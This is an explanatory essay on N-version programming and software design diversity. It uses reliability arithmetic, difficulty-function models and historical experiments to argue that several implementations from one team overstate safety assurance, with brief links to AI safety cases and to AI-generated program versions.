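# Why evidence from one team's multiple implementations overstates safety assurance

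## What several implementations are supposed to show about safety

In engineering, redundancy means giving a job to more than one component so that the system keeps working when one fails, as in an airliner with four engines. Software engineers took up the idea in the late 1970s with N-version programming, in which several people or teams each write a version of a program to the same specification. The versions run side by side, and the system acts on the majority output. The method stayed rare outside safety-critical fields such as aviation and railways because N versions cost roughly N times as much as one. Language models have lowered the cost, and people have started to experiment with generating many versions again, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out.

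A team can also show other people several versions as evidence that a system is safe. Five programs that agree on an answer look like five checks of that answer. They are weaker evidence than five independent checks if one team wrote all five programs, the tests and the program that marks the tests, because a single misunderstanding could produce all of the agreement.

### Safety claims and the evidence for them

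*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues) defines safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for a system's users and its environment. A safety claim is a claim that a particular system has this property, nearly always for one use, in one setting, and up to some probability of failure. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that the software that shuts down Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency had to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, though the regulator eventually accepted once in 1,000.

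Claims about AI systems rarely include a number like that. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts them into those that assert safety outright, those that hold only under stated constraints, and those that rest on the system's capabilities. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, stresses that they are claims of absence. A developer can use examples to show that a model is able to write good code, but to show that it will never help with a serious attack, the developer has to rule out cases nobody has seen yet.

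A safety case sets out such a claim and its support as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. British nuclear regulation formally introduced safety cases in 1965. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace how they recently spread to AI, where Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written them into their safety frameworks and the UK AI Security Institute made them a research agenda in 2024. Feakins, Habli and Morgan criticise how the idea has been adapted. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, with testing as one step among many, while AI safety cases tend to argue that a model is safe because its developer looked for problems before release and found none. If they are right, AI safety cases depend more on tests than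 aviation safety cases do, so the quality of the tests matters more.

The evidence can come from a test suite or an evaluation. A test suite is a collection of inputs with an oracle, which is a way of deciding whether each output is right. The oracle can be an expected answer, a person, another model, or a reference implementation, which is a program whose output is treated as correct when other programs are tested. An evaluation tests a whole system in the same way, for instance by giving a model several hundred dangerous requests and having an oracle grade the replies.

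Working out the correct output for every test is slow and expensive, so engineers have also proposed running two versions on many inputs and taking an output as correct wherever the two agree. Knight and Leveson noted in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-version Programming* that this argument, like the argument for voting, assumes that two separately written programs are unlikely to go wrong in the same way. They tested that assumption in a 1986 experiment and rejected it.

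### Faults, failures and coincident failures

A fault is a mistake in the text of a program, and a failure is a wrong or missing output on a particular input. For example, a program may be required to shut a reactor down when the temperature is 350 degrees or above. If the programmer writes "above 350" instead, the fault is present from the start, but the program fails only when the reading is exactly 350.

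The program will also fail every time the reading is exactly 350. Littlewood and colleagues explain that we can still speak of its probability of failure because its inputs are unpredictable. Nobody knows which readings a reactor will produce next year, so nobody knows when the program will receive one it handles wrongly. Its probability of failure is the probability of receiving such an input.

A coincident failure occurs when two or more versions fail on the same input, whether or not their faults are alike. A second programmer might get the comparison right but round the temperature down first, so that 350.0, stored as 349.9999, becomes 349. The two mistakes are unrelated, but both programs leave the reactor running.

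Two versions fail independently when knowing that one has failed on a randomly chosen input does not change the probability that the other fails on it. The probability that both fail is the product of their separate probabilities if and only if this condition holds. The word "independent" causes much confusion because people also use it for programmers who did not talk to each other. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, warn that "independent programming" differs from errors that show up independently. Programmers working separately can still mishandle the same inputs, since some inputs are harder than others for nearly everyone. The difficulty function, introduced later, expresses this mathematically.

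In the extreme case, the backup is an exact copy of the primary system. In 1996, the guidance computer of the Ariane 5 rocket encountered a number too large for it, shut down and handed control to its backup. Downer (2009) recounts in *When Failure is an Option* that the backup ran identical software, encountered the same number and shut down a few milliseconds later.

### The arithmetic of voting

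Suppose three versions each fail on 1 input in 1,000, and the output is a plain yes or no, so any two failing versions form a wrong majority. If the versions fail independently, any given pair fails together with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. There are three pairs, so the vote would be wrong on about three inputs in a million, about 330 times less often than a single version. The exact formula, which Butler and Finelli also use, is 3p² − 2p³, where p is the failure probability of one version and the second term corrects for counting a triple failure three times.

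If a tenth of each version's failures instead come from a cause common to all three, perhaps a sentence in the specification that everyone misread, then all three versions fail together on 1 input in 10,000 and the vote can't correct the error. Reliability engineers call this a common cause failure. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, quotes a NASA definition of the term as the failure of more than one component due to a shared cause. The other nine tenths of the failures are still independent, and they add 3 × 0.0009², or about 2.4 in a million. The system therefore fails on about 102 inputs in a million, or roughly 1 in 10,000, even though each version is as reliable as before.

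| Share of each version's failures with a common cause | Wrong majorities per million inputs | Improvement over one version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 330 times |
| 1% | 13 | 77 times |
| 10% | 102 | 10 times |
| 50% | 501 | 2 times |
| All | 1,000 | none |

Most of the benefit is lost by the second row, and adding more versions would not restore it. When a tenth of the failures are shared by all versions, a vote among seventy versions still goes wrong on 1 input in 10,000, because all seventy fail on those inputs.

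### The arithmetic of evidence

If a safe system passes every check and an unsafe one passes any given check with probability 0.1, a pass is ten times as likely from a safe system as from an unsafe one. After a pass, a person should multiply their earlier odds that the system is safe by this figure, called the likelihood ratio. Someone who began at even odds would end at 10 to 1, or a probability of about 91%.

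If an unsafe system has a 0.1 chance of passing each of three checks, and the results are independent, its chance of passing all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001. If safe systems always pass, three passes favour "safe" by 1,000 to 1, and someone who began at even odds would be 99.9% sure that the system is safe.

Suppose instead that 8% of unsafe systems have a flaw that all three checks miss, perhaps because the same people designed the checks and never thought of the flaw. Each check still passes 10% of unsafe systems overall, so someone who studied the checks one at a time would notice no difference. Because the 8% pass every check, the other 92% must pass any one check only about 2.2% of the time (0.08 + 0.92 × 0.022 ≈ 0.1), and they almost never pass all three. An unsafe system therefore passes all three checks with a probability of just over 0.08, and three passes favour "safe" by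 about 12.5 to 1, compared with 10 to 1 for a single pass. The second and third checks raise the observer's confidence that the system is safe from 91% to just under 93%. More checks that miss the same flaw could never raise the ratio above 12.5 to 1, because the 8% would pass those too.

The 8% is invented, and in practice nobody knows the real figure, but the ceiling does not depend on this example. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, derive a similar ceiling by treating a safety case as a set of "legs", each of which combines some evidence with the assumptions that give the evidence its meaning. For example, a leg's evidence might leave 10% doubt even if its assumptions were true, and there might be a 10% chance that they are false. If one cautiously counts the claim as false whenever the assumptions are,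 the leg supports 81% confidence. More evidence of the same kind can raise that to at most 90%.

A second leg of equal strength helps to the extent that its assumptions hold when the first leg's are false. If both sets of assumptions are false together only 1% of the time, as chance alone would produce, confidence rises from 81% to 89.1%. If they are false together 5% of the time, it rises to 85.5%. If the two sets are always true or false together, confidence stays at 81%.

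Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a fuller model in which one leg is a set of tests marked by an oracle and the other is a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. They expect that someone who learned that the specification was wrong would also trust the oracle less. With one reasonable choice of numbers, the second leg still cuts the doubt from 12% to 4.5%. With another, 17,921 tests without a failure *lower* confidence in the claim from 99.6% to 66.8%, because so long a run without failures suggests a broken oracle, and a broken oracle suggests a bad specification. Littlewood and Wright found that second case by searching numerically for odd results and take no position on whether real experts ever hold such beliefs, so it shows that the effect is possible but not that it is typical.

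### What one team has in common

Downer describes a Lockheed L-1011 airliner that suffered a multiple engine failure. Investigators found that one crew had serviced all three engines and made the same mistake on each, refitting the oil lines without the seals that stop them leaking in flight. The engines were physically separate, but the shared mistake meant that their failures were not independent.

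A team that writes several versions, and then tests and evaluates them, can connect its versions in at least six ways:

- Its reading of the specification. If the team takes an ambiguous sentence the wrong way, the mistake goes into every version and into the expected answers as well.
- Its training. Downer expects designs to converge when the designers come from similar professional cultures and receive the problem in similar terms. Versions that all come from one language model share their training in a more literal sense.
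- Its tools, such as compilers and libraries. A defect in a shared library is present in every version that calls it.
- Its tests. Programmers who debug against the same tests remove the same faults, and whatever those tests miss is free to survive in all the versions.
- Its reference program. If this is wrong, a version with the same mistake passes and a correct version fails, and the team may then "repair" the correct one.
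- Its incentives. The same deadline, or the same hope of a publishable result, bears on the people who write the code and on the people who decide when they have tested it enough.

This can happen without carelessness or bad faith, and it is not unusual for the evidence behind a safety claim to come from a single source. Navaie reviewed ten AI alignment papers, and none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study (an attempt by outsiders to make the system misbehave) of its central claim. This was a small pilot in which one person coded the papers, and the true share of papers with such a check could be as high as 28%.

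### Improving a system and justifying confidence in it

Redundancy improves reliability even when the versions share some failures. In the table, with a tenth of the failures in common, the vote is still ten times as reliable as one version. But someone who assumes the versions fail independently would predict only three wrong majorities in a million, which is too low by a factor of 34.

People often confuse making a system dependable with justifying confidence that it is. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish methods that give a system the ability to deliver a service people can trust from methods that aim at confidence in that ability. In Downer's history, redundancy began as the first kind of method and then became the second as well. Engineers adopted it in the 1950s to build reliable machines out of unreliable parts, and soon noticed that by multiplying failure probabilities they could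 also *demonstrate* levels of reliability far beyond anything they could measure in a laboratory. Downer observes that redundancy's critics object to this multiplication and rarely to redundancy itself.

Littlewood and colleagues say that two versions of a program, each failing on no more than 1 demand in 1,000, do not justify a claim of one in a million for the pair, whose reliability can be known only by measuring the pair itself. Multiplying the two figures is tempting because it seems to avoid a great deal of testing. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that it takes about 4,600 demands without a failure to be 99% confident that a program fails on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. By the same reasoning, one in a million would take about 4.6 million demands, but someone who tests two versions on 4,600 demands each and multiplies the results appears to reach it after 9,200.

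Measurement may not show whether the versions fail independently, either. Butler and Finelli imagine three versions, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in any hour. If they failed independently, the voted system's failure probability would be about 3 in 10 billion per hour. Suppose coincident failures actually occur at a rate of 1 in 10 million per hour, over 300 times worse. An engineer could run the system for a hundred years, most likely never see one, and would be tempted to take the clean record as proof of independence.

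Tests also both improve a program and provide evidence about it. Repairing forty faults that a test suite exposes improves the program, whoever wrote the suite. How much a later clean pass on that suite should reassure anyone depends on what its writers failed to think of. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) further separates the confidence a decision requires from the confidence the argument actually provides. Airbus used diverse software in the flight controls of the A320 and its successors for the benefit of redundancy, but the aircraft's airworthiness certification did not rely on it.

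## The case that several implementations multiply assurance

Engineers triplicated hardware before software, having three identical units do the same computation and vote on the result. This works against physical faults because a broken wire or worn component usually affects one unit at a time. It doesn't protect against a mistake in a program, as Ariane 5's identical backup showed. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, concludes that each program in the set must be written separately. He traces the idea to 1834, when Dionysius Lardner, describing Charles Babbage's calculating engine, recommended that separate computers (then people) repeat a calculation, preferably by different methods.

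Algirdas Avizienis and Liming Chen developed the idea into a procedure at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and published it in 1977 and 1978. The procedure rested on their conjecture that separate programming efforts would "greatly reduce the probability of identical software faults" in two or more versions. They did not quantify the reduction. In 1985 Avizienis hypothesized more strongly that errors in the versions' results are "uncorrelated", which for failures amounts to "independent". Knight and Leveson quote this hypothesis against him in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Much of the case for several implementations needs only the weaker conjecture, but some of it needs the stronger hypothesis.

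### From specification to vote

A coordinating team first writes the specification. It should state completely what the program must do, because an ambiguity can lead the teams to the same mistake. It should leave out how to do it, because a hint about method pushes them towards the same solution. The specification can also require the versions to differ in language, algorithm, tools or testing method. This is called forced diversity, and it goes further than keeping the teams apart. Sometimes two groups write separate specifications from the same user requirements.

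Separate teams then write the versions. Avizienis's *Dependable Computing Depends on Structured Fault Tolerance* lists rules for isolating the teams, including a ban on technical discussion between them, widely separated offices, different computers and protected files. The rules are meant to close "fault leaks", the routes by which one mistake can reach several versions, such as a casual conversation or a flawed manual or compiler that everyone uses. A team with a question sends it in writing to the coordinating team, which replies to that team or to all of them and keeps a record. If two versions later show related faults, investigators can search the record for the leak.

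The versions run together under a supervising program, which compares their results at cross-check points named in the specification. Suppose three versions of a landing program compute an altitude of 1,002, 1,003 and 640 feet, and the specification allows a difference of 5 feet. The supervising program accepts the first two results as a consensus and can use data from those versions to restore the third to a correct state, so that it can rejoin the vote. If two versions had made the same error, this recovery step would replace the correct version's data with wrong data.

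Avizienis thinks it may be better to write one version and test it extensively or prove it correct than to write several when the function is very simple, or when its specification is so detailed that it leaves the programmers few choices.

### The six-language study

In the late 1980s the UCLA group applied the procedure to an automatic landing program for an airliner. Programmers wrote six versions, in Pascal, C, Ada, Modula-2, Prolog and T (a dialect of Lisp). The group removed 82 faults before accepting the versions and found only one identical pair among them. Testing after acceptance revealed five more faults, including another identical pair, and code inspection revealed six more, all different.

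Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* attributes the two common faults to lapses in procedure. Some text in the specification was illegible, and no one responded to a change to the specification. The group changed the procedure to prevent both. In the next experiment, a flight controller, 11 of 12 versions had no known faults after two rounds of acceptance testing. But that testing was far more extensive than in earlier experiments, so the result can't be attributed to the new procedure alone.

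Avizienis and his colleagues believed the six-language result showed that a disciplined process works, and they blamed Knight and Leveson's contrary result on a "casual programming process". *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* gives them some support. It describes a project with twenty versions and 61 distinct faults. Fewer than 12% of the faults were correlated, and proper testing would easily have caught most of those.

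The six-language study is good evidence that separate teams can write programs with few identical faults. It is much weaker evidence about how often the programs fail together, because different faults can cause coincident failures and, as Knight and Leveson object, the group published no failure rates. Six versions also give only 15 pairs to compare, while Knight and Leveson's 27 give 351. Identical faults made up two of the five that testing found after acceptance, compared with two of the 82 found before. Five faults are too few to establish a trend, but the earlier tests had missed all of them.

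### Cheaper reliability and easier testing

Avizienis suggested in 1984 that combining versions that had not undergone the usual verification and validation might "decrease cost while increasing reliability". By 1990 he also expected faster releases and more competition among suppliers, since a buyer could get versions from small, geographically scattered firms. Knight and Leveson report a proposal to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists.

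The economic argument for writing several versions is better than it may sound, because the last few faults in a program take a lot of work to find. Simcox (1988), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, a review for Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, describes a model in which making one program ten times as reliable can take 100 times as much testing and debugging. Writing more versions takes much less work than that. In the Project on Diverse Software (PODS), in which English, Norwegian and Finnish teams each wrote a program to shut down a nuclear reactor, one version took nearly 1,000 hours and all three took nearly 2,300. In the earlier voting example, three versions that shared a tenth of their failures were still ten times as reliable together as one alone. If the model is even roughly right, voting can achieve that gain with less work than further testing, even when the versions don't fail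 independently.

Several versions also make testing easier, because engineers can compare their outputs and investigate only the disagreements, a method called back-to-back testing. The PODS teams ran about 600,000 such tests on three programs that had already passed their acceptance tests, and found seven more faults. Five were in one version only. The other two were each in two versions, and only comparison with the third version exposed them.

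A team can find faults this way as long as some of the versions' failures differ. But it can treat every agreed output as correct only if identical wrong answers are rare compared with the failure rate it hopes to demonstrate. Avizienis was optimistic about this too, observing that a consensus of versions may be more reliable than the "gold" program, the reference implementation that an expert usually supplies.

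He also argued that multiple versions protect against sabotage. A saboteur would have to hide the same malicious code in a majority of the versions, which is difficult when separate teams write and maintain them. A single team that writes every version gives up this protection.

### Systems that can stop safely

Some of the first systems to use diverse software had two versions and no voting. Two versions can't form a majority when they disagree, but the disagreement shows that something is wrong, which is enough to keep some systems safe. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control points and signals around Gothenburg. Knight and Leveson report that the signals turned red when the programs gave different results. This could delay trains, but it kept a fault in one program from causing a collision.

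The Airbus A310 used the same principle for its slats and flaps, the movable surfaces on the front and rear edges of the wings. Unexpected or uneven movement was dangerous, but the crew could fly and land with the surfaces frozen in place. Each control channel therefore had two programs, which separate teams wrote for different microprocessors. A motor moved the surfaces only if both programs commanded it, and the system applied brakes if they disagreed. A central committee settled questions about the specification and checked that the teams were using different solutions.

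According to Simcox, the developers thought the second program had added nothing to the total development cost. It had helped to clarify the specification and win certification, and running the two programs against each other had reduced the need to test individual modules. By May 1985 the aircraft had flown 750,000 hours with no reported erroneous movement of the surfaces. That is encouraging, but it is compatible with a dangerous failure rate of one in a million hours, and the design target was less than one in a billion.

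A pair like this can be valuable even if its versions often fail together. Simcox describes a follow-up to Knight and Leveson's experiment that tested every possible pair of their 27 programs, which were known not to fail independently. On average, a single program gave a wrong answer on about 700 inputs in a million, while a pair agreed on a wrong answer on only about 14, a fiftyfold improvement. However, at least one program in the pair failed on nearly 1,400 inputs in a million, so a system that stopped at every disagreement would stop about twice as often as a single program would fail.

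An aircraft can't stop its main flight controls in the same way. The A320's designers kept the self-checking pairs but put them in two types of computer, with different software in each. One computer flies the aircraft while another stands by, so if a fault shuts down one type, the other can take over. This gives continuous control without a majority vote, but it requires four versions of the software.

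### Versions that cost almost nothing

The main practical objection to this approach was the cost of writing extra versions, but that doesn't apply when the versions already exist. In a blog post, *Independence in N-Version Programming*, Regehr points out that there are dozens of separately written C compilers, so an engineer worried about compiler bugs could compile a program with several of them and use the majority result. His group had spent nearly three years generating random C programs and comparing the results from different compilers. Across about 300 bugs, they never saw two independent compilers produce the same wrong result. The comparison would have missed any mistake that every compiler made, as Regehr acknowledges, but it would have caught one shared by two compilers when others were right.

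Regehr's explanation is that these bugs tend to lie deep inside the compilers' optimisers, where each compiler represents programs in its own way and solves its own internal problems. He guesses that in experiments like Knight and Leveson's, more of the difficulty came from the specification, which every programmer had to interpret. If so, the value of another version depends a lot on whether the difficulty lies in the specification or in each version's internals.

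AI systems can now write new versions of a program on request. The UCLA studies used 99 programmers between 1975 and about 1990. In 2026, as Shape of Code reports, researchers had coding agents from five vendors write 69 versions of Knight and Leveson's program, and another project generated 34 chess engines in 17 programming languages. Forced diversity has also become easy, since a developer can get a version in another language by asking for one.

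Agents in separate sessions also need no supervision to follow the UCLA ban on discussion. But Avizienis counted common flaws in training among the fault leaks, which is a problem for versions all written by one language model. Using models from several vendors comes closer to what he had in mind. Somebody still has to write the specification, which he considered the key to success, and cheap coding does not correct a mistake in that specification.

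Shape of Code suggests that AI-written code may not need to be as reliable as compiler-generated machine code, as long as vendors ensure that the models' mistakes are not correlated. This revives the old hope of building a very reliable system from mediocre versions, but the condition is hard to meet.

### How much testing independence would save

Suppose a customer wants a system that fails on no more than 3 inputs in a million. Under the earlier rule for 99% confidence, the developer of a single program would need to run about 1.5 million test inputs without a failure. If three versions fail independently and the system takes a majority vote, each version can fail on 1 input in 1,000, so each needs only about 4,600 tests without a failure. If the versions share a tenth of their failures, each version's failure rate has to be about 33 times lower to meet the same target.

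| System | Permitted failure rate of each version | Clean tests needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 1 in 333,000 | 1.5 million |
| Three versions failing independently | 1 in 1,000 | 14,000 |
| Three versions sharing a tenth of their failures | 1 in 33,000 | 460,000 |

Three versions still reduce the testing needed by a factor of about three when they share a tenth of their failures, compared with about 110 when they share none. But a developer can claim even the smaller reduction only if they know that the versions share no more than a tenth of their failures.

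## The case that failures are shared and diversity must be measured

Programs written separately can still fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), at NASA, used this observation in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* to prove that versions written in complete isolation should still fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. The benefit of extra versions therefore has to be measured, because it can't be calculated from the reliability of each one.

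### The difficulty function

In the model, writing a version means drawing one program at random from all those that programmers might write to a given specification, with some programs more likely to be drawn than others. The difficulty function θ(x) is the probability that a program drawn this way fails on input x. If a tenth of programmers would write a program that mishandles a reactor temperature of exactly 350 degrees, θ is 0.1 at that input.

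Two separately written versions are two independent draws, so they fail independently on any fixed input x. Each fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)².

In use, nobody knows which input will come next. Write E for the average over all inputs, counting each input in proportion to how often it occurs. One version fails on a random input with probability E[θ], and two versions both fail with probability E[θ²]. The variance of θ is, by definition, E[θ²] − E[θ]², so:

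P(both fail) = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The first term is the product of the two failure probabilities, which would be the probability of both versions failing if their failures were independent. The second term can't be negative, and it is zero only if θ is the same for every input that can occur. Separately written versions therefore fail independently only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose θ is 0.1 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest. Each version fails on 0.01 × 0.1 of all inputs, or 1 in 1,000. Two versions both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate of 1 in a million expected if they failed independently. When one version fails, we know the input came from the hard 1%, so the chance that the other fails too is 1 in 10 rather than 1 in 1,000.

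A second version adds less protection when the hard inputs are even harder. Littlewood and colleagues give an example in which θ, the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on a given input, is as high as 0.7 on some inputs. A single version fails on 58 inputs in 10,000, and both versions in a pair fail on 37.

Better programmers would not necessarily remove the dependence. If θ were 0.3 on every input, the versions would fail often but independently. Good programs usually handle nearly all inputs correctly and fail on a few awkward ones, which makes θ vary. For this reason, Eckhardt and Lee warn against taking a low θ as a sign of independence.

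The model assumes the best case for N-version programming, in which separate development has worked perfectly and, on any given input, one version's failure doesn't change the probability that the other fails. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) attributes the result to ambiguous specifications and programmers' similar training. Both could make some inputs hard, but the proof requires only that difficulty varies between inputs, whatever the cause. Versions from a single team are not independent draws, which can add further dependence.

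The result is an average over all the pairs of versions that programmers might produce, and a particular pair can do much better or worse. Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014), in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, reanalysed 162 pairs from Knight and Leveson's experiment, each combining a version from one university with a version from another. Failures were positively correlated in only 36 of the pairs, but on average the pairs failed together about 30 times as often as they would have if the versions had failed independently.

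### Voting when inputs differ in difficulty

The same reasoning applies to a majority vote, one input at a time. On an input with difficulty θ, the earlier formula for three versions gives a failure probability of 3θ² − 2θ³, and averaging this over the inputs gives the system's failure probability. The table compares three cases, in each of which a single version fails on 1,000 inputs in a million.

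| Versions in the vote | Failures per million if independent | θ = 0.1 on 1 input in 100 | θ = 0.6 on 1 input in 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 3 | 280 | 1,080 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 86 | 1,138 |
| 7 | 0.00004 | 27 | 1,184 |

In the last column, voting makes the system worse. Most programmers get the hard inputs wrong, so adding versions to the vote makes a wrong majority more likely. Someone who knew only that each version fails on 1 input in 1,000 could not tell which column applied.

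Eckhardt and Lee prove that a vote is, on average, at least as reliable as a single version if θ never exceeds 0.5. Inputs where θ exceeds 0.5 set a minimum failure probability for the system, however many versions it uses. In one of their examples, seven versions are best and adding more makes the system less reliable.

They also calculated how many versions a system would need to get below one failure in a billion. They assumed that every version handles the same 99% or so of inputs correctly and that θ is between 0.01 and 0.1 on the rest, so an average version fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. The system would need 17 versions, whereas five would be enough if versions failed independently. They had no data on real values of θ, so the distribution was a guess, though not an especially pessimistic one.

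### Different methods and negative covariance

Eckhardt and Lee's model describes teams that work separately and are free to choose their methods. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended it to forced diversity. Suppose one version must be written using method A and the other using method B, where a method might be a programming language, a way of testing or a whole development process. Each method has its own population of likely programs and therefore its own difficulty function, θA or θB.

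On a fixed input x, the two versions both fail with probability θA(x) × θB(x). Averaging over inputs gives:

P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance replaces the variance in the earlier formula. It equals that variance if the two methods are identical, and it is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. Unlike a variance, it can be negative.

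Suppose that method A has θ = 0.1 on 1% of inputs, as before, and that method B has θ = 0.1 on a different 1%. No input is hard for both, so the two versions never fail together. This is better than independence, under which they would fail together on 1 input in a million. The outcome depends on how far the two sets of hard inputs overlap:

| Share of B's hard inputs that are also hard for A | Both versions fail, per million inputs |
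|---|---|
| 100% | 100 |
| 50% | 50 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 1% | 1 (independence) |
| 0% | 0 |

If B's hard inputs were scattered at random, the overlap would be 1%. The methods do better than independence only if they overlap less than that. Two methods that share only 10% of their hard inputs would still fail together ten times as often as independence predicts.

Mixing methods helps even when the covariance is positive. Because (θA − θB)² is never negative, θA × θB is at most the average of θA² and θB². The probability that both versions in a mixed pair fail is therefore no higher than the average of the probabilities for a pair written with A and a pair written with B. Someone with no reason to prefer either method should use both. Littlewood and Miller showed that, for systems that fail only if every version fails, spreading the versions as evenly as possible over equally good methods is best.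 With five versions and three methods, for example, a split of two, two and one is better than three, one and one.

Adding a different method doesn't always help. Littlewood and colleagues point out that if method B is much less reliable than method A, two versions written with A may be better than one of each. Under majority voting, mixing methods can also do worse than using one. Suppose a specification has three awkward inputs. Every program written with method A fails on the first and second, every B program on the second and third, and every C program on the first and third. A vote among three A programs fails on two inputs, while a vote among one program of each kind fails on all three, because two of the three programs fail on each input.

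Negative covariance has occurred in practice. Littlewood and Miller found it in data from an experiment where researchers had deliberately inserted errors into programs, though Littlewood and colleagues call that case contrived. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) provides a more natural example. It paired old human-written solutions to three programming-contest problems with solutions written by language models. On one problem, roughly 43% of the human programs failed on about three quarters of the test inputs, but only about 2.5% of the commercial models' programs failed on those inputs. Some human–model pairs on this problem failed together less often than they would have if their failures were independent. On all three problems, pairs drawn only from the human programs, or only from the models' programs, failed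 together more often than independence would predict.

A developer can't assume such a result in advance. That would mean claiming that the inputs hard for one method are easy for the other, and Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify that claim for a real application. Developers seldom know a method's weaknesses, and when they do, they usually know which mistakes it encourages but not how often those mistakes will cause failures in use. In *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, Littlewood and Strigini (2000) similarly found that existing knowledge supported no strong general recommendations about which practices to use.

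### What forced diversity guarantees

Popov and colleagues looked for benefits that would remain even if different methods didn't lead to different mistakes. They considered a system that fails only when both its versions fail, such as a reactor that either of two programs can shut down. This system can't fail more often than the better of its two versions, so it can miss a reliability target only if both versions miss it. If the two teams miss the target independently, the chance that the system misses it is at most the product of their individual chances.

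This argument requires the quality of the versions to be independent, which is a weaker condition than independence between their failures. The argument holds even if the worse version fails on every input on which the better one fails. If each of two teams has a 68% chance of writing a fault-free program, a project can be 90% sure that at least one version is free of faults. But having one team write both versions undermines this condition, because whatever made the first version poor may also affect the second.

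Forcing diversity can improve this guarantee. Suppose that method A produces a faulty program 3% of the time and method B 30% of the time, but nobody knows beforehand which is better. If the project requires one version from each method, the chance that both are faulty is at most 0.03 × 0.30, or 0.9%. If each team chooses its own method and is equally likely to pick either, the limit rises to 2.7%. If teams choose the better method 70% of the time, the limit is still 1.2%. Popov and colleagues show that free choice gives the stronger guarantee only when teams choose the better method with a probability above 1/(1 + √k), where k is the lower fault rate divided by the higher. Here k is 0.1, so the threshold is 76%.

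Forcing diversity is therefore a good precaution for a developer who doesn't know which method is better. The choice is harder if the developer knows that method A is better, because using A twice would reduce the limit to 0.09% but give up the chance that different methods will produce different mistakes.

These figures are upper limits, and Popov and colleagues say that existing models can't predict the actual effect. In their example, which uses contest programs in C and Pascal, pairs with one program in each language failed on at least one test input in common 1.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% for pairs chosen without regard to language. Requiring both languages helped because it put a Pascal program in every pair, and the Pascal programs were less often faulty. When both programs in a pair were faulty, the mixed-language pairs avoided failing together less often than the others (24%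 compared with 40%), so the improvement did not come from separating the mistakes. Only three Pascal programs had faults, however, so these percentages could easily have come out differently.

### One good version or several

Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, argued for developing several versions rather than spending the money on making one version very good, especially where failure is expensive. He accepted that the versions would not fail independently, but held that voting among ordinary programs improves reliability by more than the best available development methods improve a single program.

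Hatton also expected the advantage of voting to grow as programs became more reliable. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini tested this in *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (2000), using two sets of data. They first removed the worst of Knight and Leveson's 27 programs step by step, to imitate a better development process. With all the programs included, the average three-program vote failed 19 times less often than the average single program. This advantage fell to 7 times after they removed four programs, then rose unevenly, reaching 92 times after they removed fifteen, which broadly supports Hatton.

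The second experiment had twenty programs, which researchers had tested under six conditions, some with simulated sensor failures. Voting tended to help less when the programs were more reliable. It reduced failures 64-fold in a condition where a single program failed on about 6 inputs in 1,000, but only about twofold where a single program failed on about 4 in 100,000. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini acknowledge that neither experiment was designed to answer this question. Removing bad programs afterwards differs from writing better ones, and changing the conditions changes the inputs as well as the reliability. Still, the opposite trends show that Hatton's assumption is not a general law.

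In Eckhardt and Lee's model, improving the versions can increase or reduce the advantage of a pair, depending on which failures the improvement removes. Suppose that θ, the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on a given input, is 0.1 on 1% of inputs, 0.5 on a further 1 in 10,000, and zero on the rest. A pair then fails together about 8 times less often than a single version fails. If better training halves θ on all the hard inputs, the pair's advantage doubles. If better testing instead removes every failure on the 1% but none on the very hard inputs, a single version becomes 21 times as reliable, but a pair is then only twice as reliable as a single version.

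It also depends on how much extra effort improves reliability. In the model Simcox described, a hundred times the testing makes a program ten times as reliable, so three times the testing would make it about 1.7 times as reliable. For the same money, a vote among three versions would be 3.6 times as reliable as one version if θ were 0.1 on 1% of inputs, but slightly less reliable if θ were 0.6 on 1 input in 600. The budget and the single-version reliability are the same in both cases, but a developer should build three versions in the first and test one version more in the second. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time*, a 2009 blog post, reports that in 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha compared the two uses of a finite budget and nearly always favoured one reliable version.

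Keeping teams apart can reduce the mistakes their programmers share, but it can also make errors in the specification more likely to survive, which these calculations don't include. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 airliner because separating the teams would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. Littlewood and colleagues explain that this communication is an important defence against errors in the requirements.

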